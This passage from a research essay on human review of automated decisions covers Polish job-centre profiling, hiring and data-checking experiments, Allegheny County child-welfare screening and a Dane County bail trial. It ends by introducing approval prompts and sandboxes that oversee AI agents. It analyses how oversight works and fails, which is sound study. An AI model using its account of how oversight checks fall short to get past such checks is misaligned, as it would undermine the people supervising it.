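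The interview worked poorly as a hearing. One unemployed man told the researchers that the clerk had just started asking questions, and that he did not know which profile he had been given or what the profiles were. In the later constitutional case, the labour minister pointed out that people could ask for a new profile at any time, but this was of little use to someone who did not know he had one. The minister also argued against a formal appeal, saying that the appeal body would have to assess a conversation that nobody had recorded. This is a fair practical objection, but the lack of a record also meant that nobody outside the room could check whether the ticked answers matched what the person had said.

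### How profiling ended

In December 2016 Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged profiling before the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting that people had no adequate way to contest a profile and that parliament had left the rules on their personal data to the minister. The Tribunal unanimously upheld only the second objection (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). The constitution requires a statute to set the rules for collecting personal information, but a ministerial regulation had set them. The Tribunal ruled that the provision leaving these rules to the minister would lapse after twelve months. It found the lack of a separate appeal against a profile constitutional.

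The ruling did not depend on whether clerks really reviewed the results. Parliament could have met the successful objection by moving the data rules into the statute and keeping the score, the warning in green and the four-minute interviews. Instead, it abolished profiling with effect from June 2019. According to Flaszyńska, the main reasons were the judgment, the ministry's evaluation of profiling, and criticism from the auditors and others that a profile could bar someone from help the job centre offered.

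The questionnaire remained as an optional aid. The ministry simplified it, let clerks type in replies that did not fit the list, and kept the formula for the two scales, but job centres no longer have to calculate a score. They can now offer any registered person any form of help the law provides, so a clerk can send someone on a course without first overriding the software.

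## Experiments in which reviewers work and bad outputs survive

Nobody could measure how many wrong profiles the Polish clerks let through, because no fact about an unemployed person made a profile right or wrong. Experimenters can choose a task with a known answer, or software with a known bias, and observe how reviewers respond. If reviewers examine the outputs and still let bad ones through, neglect doesn't explain the failure. These experiments are the most direct evidence of means-ends decoupling in human review, although in some of them review helped a fair amount.

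### Hiring and lending on biased advice

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to limit risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether a human decision-maker provides that protection. They first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. The same people also played a game in which they received a small loan, saw it triple and decided how much to pay back.

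The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. One version, called "fair", used a person's age, education, income and score on a short questionnaire that served as an interview. The other, called "generic", also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third of them saw grades from a fair version of the software, a third saw grades from a generic version, and the rest had no software. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more. The researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which traits it favoured.

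The professionals followed neither version closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair version no more often than the generic one. They rated the two as equally fair, although they had read a description of the one they were using.

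The software still changed who got the job or the loan. Without it, the professionals somewhat favoured women, and with the fair version this preference disappeared. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic version led them to discriminate against women instead. The detailed analysis in the longer report says that the preference for women shrank overall and reversed among male professionals. Both report that the generic version reduced Italians' chances. People mostly disregarded the advice, but a slight influence repeated over thousands of choices is enough to move the averages.

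This independent judgement did not lead to better choices. Bankers with the generic version got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, and would have got 120 by always following it. Bankers without software got 109. The pattern was the same in hiring, where the professionals did no better than if they had chosen at random. The comparison may make the software look better than it is, because the researchers trained it on these same applicants and did not test it on a separate group. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered less from automation bias than from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software even when it does better.

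No one had asked the participants to look for discrimination, and their pay depended on the applicant's performance. The experiment therefore shows that leaving the final choice to a person does not by itself keep a system's bias out of the result. It provides little evidence about reviewers whose assigned job is to find bias. In follow-up interviews with thirteen of the professionals, interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer's point of view and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

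### When a correction takes more work than a click

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 American crowdworkers a more clear-cut task. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a greenhouse gas emissions figure that AI had supposedly extracted from it. Participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables, and experts had already established the right answers.

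The experiment varied what participants had to do after marking a figure as incorrect. One randomly chosen group could move on, while the other had to find the right value and type it in. The second group corrected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, but also rejected fewer right ones. Its judgements were correct 68 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for the first group. There was no difference in accuracy once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

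The extra work thus made people less inclined to object, whether or not an objection was justified. How much that matters depends on how many outputs are wrong. Suppose the extra work lowers the catch rate by Δ*c* and the false override rate by Δ*f*, and a share *e* of the outputs is wrong. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *e*) × Δ*f* − *e* × Δ*c*.

The researchers scored seven figures per person, four of which were wrong. For accuracy to hold steady, the false override rate must have fallen by at least a third more, in percentage points, than the catch rate did. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, the same changes in the two rates would have raised accuracy considerably. An organisation that makes overrides laborious may therefore have fewer errors in total even though its reviewers catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

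Review clearly helped in this experiment, since someone who accepted all seven figures would have been right only 43 per cent of the time. But most systems in use are presumably wrong less often than four times in seven, so a net gain from review is harder to achieve.

Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each screen after the first three, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. How often they caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented numbers, about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31 per cent of mistakes about how the rules defined emissions. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it.

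Reviewers who viewed AI more favourably let more errors through and were less accurate, even on a task with an objective answer.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

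Green thinks the restriction on solely automated decisions is the easiest to evade, because almost any human involvement satisfies the letter of the law. He objects to relying on discretion because people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. Police officers in London, for instance, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were right three times as often as they actually were.

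Policies that require meaningful oversight usually call for reviewers who are free to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green found that reviewers were already free to disagree in most high-stakes settings, with little evidence that this improved decisions. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

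He also points to a difficulty in the reviewer's job that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations adopt automated systems because they do some task better than people, then ask people to check the work. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that oversight policies make bad systems respectable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. In Detroit, after a false facial recognition match led to a man's arrest, the police chief blamed his investigators and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that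 failed", although by his own admission the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

This is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of rules that organisations adopt for legitimacy. Green's examples make the charge plausible, but they don't show how often an agency would have rejected a system if it could not have promised human oversight.

Green argues that a system nobody would trust without frequent overrides needs improvement, and that an agency should not use it if it cannot be improved. He rejects the argument that evidence of people overriding badly favours removing them and letting the algorithm decide. Before adopting an algorithm, he would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works and to get public approval. He calls it an open question how far better design could improve human oversight.

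### Studies since 2022

Green's evidence came mostly from risk scores and older decision aids, and some of it was decades old. Later research supports part of his argument. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from simulated AI that favoured certain racial groups. Without recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor could be swayed by them. Kyra Wilson said in a University of Washington announcement (2025) that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious.

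These people followed the software far more often than the European professionals did, so whether reviewers trust a system too much or too little evidently depends on the setting. But in both experiments, bias in the recommendations carried over into the final choices.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but it did better than either alone when people were better. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction.

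As models improve, the reviewer's contribution can get worse even while total errors fall, because a reviewer who spoils some of a very good system's work can still leave fewer errors than one who corrected a bad system. *Humanwashing* (2026), which criticises the claim that a human in the loop guarantees oversight, therefore goes too far in inferring that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, if that means more errors in absolute terms. In medicine, too, doctors in some of the randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) did better with AI than with their usual resources, but did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

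Averages of this kind count all errors equally. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines oversight as effective if it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A reviewer who prevents a few disasters but makes many trivial mistakes could meet that standard and still lower the average accuracy.

The best evidence against dismissing human review altogether comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its software recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters decide whether to look at the list before searching for candidates themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided an available woman's chance of being selected by an available man's, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

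In vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the software's top recommendations and 0.791 among the people recruiters chose to contact from the list. The candidates they then found through their own searches raised the overall ratio to 0.854. Where recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.813. At each stage, the selection was more balanced when recruiters had looked more closely at candidates.

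Recruiters chose which vacancies to handle with the software, so the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The improvement from 0.710 to 0.791 is more convincing because it compares recommendations and choices for the same vacancies. On this measure, review reduced the system's bias but did not remove it. The study does not show that recruiters picked more capable people, and Jobindex doesn't know who got hired.

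Green's first claim therefore seems too strong as a general rule. His demand for evidence about each arrangement is better supported, since the Danish recruiters and the American participants both reviewed a biased shortlist, with opposite results.

### When more diligence would help

An employer whose reviewers let errors through will probably tell them to be more careful. Whether this works depends on why the errors got through.

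Whether care protects a reviewer from automation bias depends on when the reviewer exercises it. Researchers can measure the bias by recording a person's judgement before showing the AI's answer, then counting how often the person abandons a correct judgement for a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes this as a way to separate automation bias from other errors. Asking for a judgement first can also serve as a remedy, and Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the result.

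Extra effort is less reliable when reviewers have already seen the answer. Recchia and colleagues had participants research an AI system's answers online, and the participants became more confident even in the wrong answers. In another of their experiments, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the AI was mistaken, but gave no overall advantage. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias (*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, 2025). Awareness alone probably won't help much if people checking an answer mainly look for support for it.

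More diligence helps very little if the reviewer lacks the necessary information or knowledge. A crowdworker who doesn't understand an accounting rule can study the table for ten minutes and still misjudge the figure. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments with more optimistic results, and found that these results were probably partly due to people having knowledge the models lacked. As models' knowledge grows, reviewers lose that advantage unless someone gives them another source of information.

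Reviewers can do much better when evidence is easier to find. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), software pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in court filings about debts. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they took over a quarter less time. They made 62 per cent fewer errors about one of the balances they had to verify. They were checking paperwork rather than an automated decision, but people who review automated refusals often also need to find the one document that matters.

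When disagreeing is burdensome, a diligent reviewer may see an error and still let it pass, as a third of the surveyed Polish clerks said they mostly did. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them, so that objecting creates no extra work for the reviewer. However, their results suggest that reviewers who can object without extra work will probably also reject more correct outputs.

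Reviewers may also share the system's bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German professionals remained biased against Italians when they used the fair software. Across the whole sample, stated preferences for a gender or nationality influenced choices about as much with software as without it. More time would only have let people apply these preferences more carefully. The report contradicts itself on whether the software that favoured Germans influenced Germans or Italians more, so it does not show that people follow biased advice most readily when they already agree with it.

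The Danish recruiters' closer attention helped, presumably because their own choices were more balanced than the software's. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from the recruiters. Where reviewers and software favour the same groups, hiding such details or adding reviewers with different preferences would probably help more than asking for greater care. Someone also has to compare outcomes across many cases, because a reviewer who sees one reasonable refusal at a time cannot notice that most refusals go to the same group.

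### Twelve choices and no career

The professionals in the European experiment made twelve choices for roughly four to six euros, and the crowdworkers checked ten tables for £1.95. Neither task lasted long enough to become boring, and no wrong decision deprived an applicant of a real job or a reviewer of a promotion. Beck and colleagues warn that having to supply corrections might burden reviewers more over a longer task.

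Experiments with low stakes may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that looked for this bias. Five of the nine that found it had recruited crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did something resembling their real work. Crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly, so researchers may be mistaking some of their haste for trust in the machine.

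A real job can also make reviewers more deferential. The European interviewees were unwilling to challenge their organisations' guidelines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An experiment that leaves out the employer could therefore overstate or understate how often reviewers would catch errors at work.

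Short experiments also give people little chance to learn where a system goes wrong. At Jobindex, the gender ratio in vacancies where recruiters used the recommendations rose over the 27 months, although nobody retrained the software. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters needed time to learn its strengths and weaknesses. The pool of available CVs may also have changed, since the software's top recommendations became slightly more balanced too. The professionals in the European experiment could not have learned this way, because nobody told them how their chosen applicants had done.

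## Child-welfare screeners and bail judges who depart from the score

Officials who use risk scores in real cases have far more at stake than the participants in those experiments, and some of them often decide against the score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners choose which reports of child neglect the county investigates. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released before trial. Researchers found large differences between the decisions made in both places and those the score alone would have produced, which is evidence that human review is not always a formality. It is harder to show that the people decided better, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a family or a defendant after the opposite decision.

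### The screener's job

When someone reports a concern about a child to Allegheny County's hotline, a screener either "screens in" the report, so that an investigator visits the family, or screens it out. State law requires an investigation of every report that meets the statutory definition of abuse, so screeners mainly have discretion over reports of neglect. An investigation may bring a family help, but it can also end with a court taking the child away.

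Before August 2016, screeners relied on their own judgement. They could search the county's data warehouse for records of arrests and earlier child welfare cases involving the people named in a report. But according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the county gave screeners little guidance on using these records and could not tell whether they had read them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses hundreds of data points from such records into a score from 1, the lowest risk, to 20. Its first version used two statistical models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated. The screener saw the highest score that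 either model gave to any child in the report.

A report with a foster-care score of 18 or more was a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor could still screen it out after documenting the reasons.

According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a caseworker gathered information, assessed the risk and recommended a decision before running the tool. A supervisor then saw both the recommendation and the score and made the final decision. The county states on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page that the tool has "the singular goal of improving child safety". It has always presented the score as an aid to the screener's judgement, so a screener who simply followed the score would have been departing from the policy.

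### A fault that showed screeners the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been showing some wrong scores. Database queries had returned zeros for information that was on file, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether screeners had followed the wrong scores. Deliberately showing wrong scores in real children's cases would have been unethical. The study compared the score each screener saw with the score the tool should have shown, in 11,802 reports where the screener had a real choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

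The tool changed which reports the screeners investigated. Among reports that belonged in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the launch. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow.

Screeners still used their own judgement. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60 per cent of those the tool had underrated and around 30 per cent of the others. If they had relied on the score alone, the two shares would have been the same. Investigators do not see the score, and after visiting the families they opened a case for more than half of the underrated reports and 15 per cent of the others, so the screeners had good reason to order more investigations among the underrated reports.

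The screeners did less well when the tool overestimated a family's risk. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overrated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, they screened in for investigation 66 per cent of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. The nine-point difference shows that they had some ability to recognise mistaken flags. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have warranted a visit anyway, since a family that should have scored 16 is still high risk by the tool's own measure.

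De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the screeners as seemingly able to identify underestimated risk, but it is also possible that no one noticed an error. A caseworker who had read the correct records and written a recommendation before the score appeared only had to keep that recommendation. In the data, this would look like an override of a wrong score, and it would protect the child just as well. But the protection would have come from the caseworker's independent review of the records, so an agency that relied on screeners to spot a malfunctioning tool might find that they miss the problem.

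The study also measures error against the tool's own corrected score. It shows that people compensated for bad data, but it can't show whether they compensated for a flaw in the model, because the corrected score would have the same flaw.

### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

Black people make up 13.5 per cent of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues asked whether screeners widened or narrowed the racial gap that the score alone would have produced. They compared screeners' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating all children who scored 15 or more and no others. The county then told them that their dataset contained errors and sent a better one, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid all the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*.

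| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The original article reported the first two gaps as 20 and 9 points, so this result barely changed. The result on accuracy did change. In the first analysis, the score alone was right about 51.0 per cent of children and the screeners about 46.5 per cent, which suggested that narrowing the gap had made the screeners' decisions less accurate. In the second, the score was right about 48.4 per cent and the screeners about 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate, so there is no good evidence that the screeners' departures from the score reduced accuracy.

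The accuracy measure is weak. It counts an investigation as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. Both outcomes depend partly on the decision, because the county is less likely to remove a child whose family nobody has visited. Screeners also weren't trying to predict those outcomes.

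The researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. These workers considered the whole report and made allowances for the tool's limitations. In a blog post about the study, the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The first version of the tool used criminal history to calculate its score.

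The comparison with the score alone probably overstates how much the screeners narrowed the racial gap. Cheng and colleagues chose the threshold of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the screeners ordered. In the corrected data, however, the county would have investigated about 59 per cent of the Black and white children under the imagined policy, compared with about 47 per cent under the screeners. A county that was already investigating as many reports as it could would have needed a higher threshold. If it had investigated only the mandatory cases, it would have visited 32.5 per cent of the Black children and 20.8 per cent of the white ones. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the screeners' gap, but by much less than the gap at a threshold of 15.

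Screeners had a gap of 7.8 points before they had a score and 7.1 points afterwards (last row of the table). They may therefore have mostly kept deciding as they had before, making little deliberate effort to correct the tool. A smaller gap is also not always better, because if children in one group are in more danger, investigating both groups equally often would leave some of the children in that group unprotected.

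### Did the score help the screeners?

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the score-only comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never designed the tool to run without people. This is a fair objection to using the comparison to judge whether the county should have introduced the tool. But the comparison is still needed to find out what the human reviewers contribute, since that depends on what would happen without them.

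Their own study compares 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, made between 2010 and 2019, before and after the launch, to examine what the score contributed. Before the launch, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. This gap narrowed by about 3 points after the launch. The racial gap in how often a child left home within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or nearly half.

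Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the three authors, helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in its reputation. But the design is reasonable. They checked that the gap had not already been closing before 2016. They also had a comparison group for removals: the abuse reports that the county must always investigate, since the score could not affect whether the county investigated those. They had no such group for the screening decisions, so something else that changed in 2016 could account for part of the effect. Stapleton and colleagues found a less impressive change in their smaller dataset, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, though they counted children instead of reports, covered a shorter period and did not adjust for differences between the reports.

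A score with a wider racial gap than the screeners' could still have narrowed theirs, probably because screeners had been treating similar families differently. Before the tool launched, they were 6 points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving white children with the same underlying score. The tool had its effect mainly at the highest scores, where investigation became the default for everyone. The score seems to have made the screeners more consistent, while their discretion kept the county from reproducing the full disparity in the scores.

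Neither study of disparities directly addresses the stated goal of child safety. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, for both Black and white children, screeners sent fewer investigators to families where no removal followed and less often screened out children who were later removed. But removal is a decision by the authorities, not a direct measure of harm. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, provide better evidence from another child-protection agency, where they gave workers a score in randomly chosen cases. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. It also reduced racial disparities among low-risk children, although only 4 per cent of the children in that agency's cases were Black.

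Allegheny County still uses the tool. The second version, which Allegheny County (2019) dates to December 2018, stopped using records of public assistance and started using birth records. The third version followed in 2019, predicts only removal from home, and was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues published their study in July 2026. If the score is above 17 and any child is 16 or younger, the screener now sees "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and still needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out. If the score is low and the report involves no young children, the tool recommends screening it out, and the screener can reject that recommendation without anyone's approval.

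The evidence on wrong scores and on the score-only policy comes from the first version of the tool. Many of the screeners who used it had learned the job without a score, and their successors may depart from the score less often.

### The bail trial in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County gives firmer evidence about the effect of a score. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit, and cash bail, which the person must pay to get out of jail. A risk instrument called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate how likely they are to miss a court date, to commit a new crime and to commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

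The researchers randomly selected which cases would come to the judge with this assessment. The judge could reject its recommendation, and decided the other cases without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests from an interim dataset covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. The paper presents the results as an illustration of its method, and the research group's publication list does not yet include a final analysis.

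The judge didn't always agree with the formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the number of cases:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Formula chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Formula chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

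The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 24 per cent when the judge had. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the formula recommended it in 36 per cent.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge these decisions by what each person would have done on a signature bond. Releasing someone on a signature bond counts as a missed risk if they are arrested again, and imposing cash bail counts as needless if the person would not have been. Researchers can see missed risks but not needless bail, because nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

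The trial avoids this problem by comparing two groups. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. In each group, the judge released some of these people and needlessly set cash bail for the rest. So if the judge released a larger share of them in one group, the share given needless bail must be lower in that group by the same amount.

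Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 750, of whom 150 are arrested again and 600 are not. With the score, the judge releases 760, of whom 148 are arrested again and 612 are not. Missed risks have fallen by 2 and needless bail by 12, so total errors have fallen by 14. The reduction is the same whether needless bail fell from 150 to 138 or from 100 to 88, so it can be calculated without knowing the original number of errors.

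In general, let *m* be the share of people whom the judge released and the police arrested again, and *r* the share whom the judge released and who stayed out of trouble. Giving the judge the score changes the share of wrong decisions by

(*m* with the score − *m* without) − (*r* with the score − *r* without).

If needless bail seems better or worse than a missed risk, one can multiply the second bracket by a weight. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way whether or not the judge saw a score, and that one case does not affect the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more likely to hold.

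The score alone is harder to assess, because the formula never decided a case by itself. Where it agrees with the judge, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements help compare the two. In the group without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and researchers know how they behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail and the formula would not have, so researchers don't know how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. They therefore calculate a range, from all of those people offending to none. They narrow it with information from the other group, where the judge released some similar people.

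Although the range is wide, the formula would probably have produced more needless bail than the judge did. At worst for the judge, bail was needless in all 89 of those cases. Even then, the formula would have produced more needless bail if more than 89 of the 195 people whom the judge released (46 per cent) stayed out of trouble. About three quarters of all the people in the data were not arrested again. The people whom the formula picked out for cash bail were presumably riskier than average, but they would have had to be much riskier for the share who stayed out of trouble to fall below 46 per cent.

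### What the trial found

Giving the judge the score made no statistically significant difference to the number of wrong decisions, missed risks or cases of needless bail. The judge agreed with the formula more often, by 5.6 percentage points, but got no better at knowing when to reject its recommendation. The estimates are fairly precise, though a small benefit or harm remains possible.

The score alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, overall and among men and non-white people in particular, while the number of missed risks was not clearly different. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed risk, the judge without the score does better overall than the score alone. At lower ratios, the data do not show which is better. The researchers tried ratios from a hundredth to a hundred and found none at which the data showed the score alone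 to be better.

They tested the language model Llama 3 in the same way, and it too would have imposed more needless bail. Llama 3 is now old and had only the assessment's own inputs, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems could do with a full case file.

Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the definition of a wrong decision considers only what a person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as the correct decision for someone who would commit a crime on either kind of release, even though it does not prevent the crime.

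### Supplying a score and leaving the decision to a judge

The trial has different implications for two policies. The first is to give judges a score so that they make better decisions. The court provided the score, but in these data the judges' decisions did not improve. If the full trial confirms this, the policy is a clear case of means-ends decoupling.

The second policy is to have a judge decide instead of the formula. This changed the outcome for many people, who were released on a signature bond but would have faced cash bail under the formula. If one purpose of keeping a judge is to protect defendants from a formula's mistakes, the policy was achieving that purpose.

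Whether "human oversight of the algorithm" appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Judges who see the score do no better than judges who don't. They appear to do much better than the score alone, but they would have provided most of that benefit without seeing it.

Officials may be able to gain part of the judge's advantage easily by changing the formula, which reflects choices about a county's resources and its tolerance for risk. If Dane County made the formula recommend cash bail less often, the county might prevent much of the needless bail without a judge. The judge would still be useful in cases where facts outside the formula matter, but the trial does not show how many such cases there are.

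In Allegheny County both policies seem to have had some effect. Screeners with a score made different choices from screeners without one, but their choices also differed greatly from those the score alone would have produced. The score had more influence there than in Dane County, possibly because a high score made investigation the default, whereas the Dane County judge could reject a recommendation without anyone's approval. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) use a second randomised trial, in Utah, to look for ways to improve the bail instrument.

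### What these reviewers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why screeners coped with the wrong scores. They could not test these reasons by changing the screeners' work, so they offer them as beliefs based on their analysis and on conversations with county staff.

The most plausible reason is that screeners had information besides the score. They had the details of the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The fault provides indirect evidence for this, because screeners shown a wrong score could hardly have responded to the underlying risk without another source. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, reportedly signed refusals without opening a file. The bail judge, like the screeners, had another source of information, in this case a hearing, but the study did not test whether anything said there improved the decisions.

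De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention time to inspect the records. This is less certain, because Rittenhouse and colleagues write that screeners may not have time to review in detail everything that goes into the score. Screeners probably had more time than Polish job-centre clerks, who often had a few minutes per interview, but no one varied the time available or measured its effect.

Screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the Dane County judge stayed in practice by deciding about half of the trial's cases without a score. Neither study compared experienced people with newcomers who had always worked with a score. In Allegheny County, caseworkers wrote down a recommendation before they saw the score. Laboratory studies suggest that this order helps, but the county had no group that worked in the opposite order for comparison.

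Real authority to disagree, though on most lists of explanations, isn't enough to explain why some reviewers depart from the score. Polish clerks could change a profile if they typed a justification, but they almost never changed one. Allegheny supervisors also had to document their reasons, yet they screened out about a third of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory. The county expected staff to disagree with the score sometimes, which may have made the paperwork less intimidating.

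A Polish clerk could save time by accepting every profile, but if screeners in Allegheny County had accepted every high score, they would have sent investigators more families than the county could visit. Somebody had to decide which high scores to disregard, and that need could also explain some of the departures from the score without any special skill or courage on the screeners' part.

Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to find out which of their departures from the score had been mistakes. They still made useful distinctions, though such feedback might seem essential for doing so.

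The bail trial varied only one of these differences, whether the judge saw the score, and the Allegheny studies relied on the tool's launch and an accidental fault. Some of the other conditions would be hard to test, because withholding records from a screener could endanger a child. The order of work would be easier to test, since a county could randomly choose whether caseworkers see the score before or after writing their recommendation, and everyone would still have the same information by the time the supervisor decides.

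## Users who approve the actions of AI agents

A screener in Allegheny County could open a family's records before deciding how to interpret the score, whereas a person who supervises an AI agent often gets one line of code and a choice between yes and no. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The user sets a goal, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for programmers.

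The usual safeguard is the approval prompt. Before certain actions, such as running a command or sending an email, the agent shows the user what it proposes to do and goes ahead only if the user allows it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how this works in Codex. A "sandbox" limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet, and the agent may have to ask before going outside those limits. The user can approve the action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

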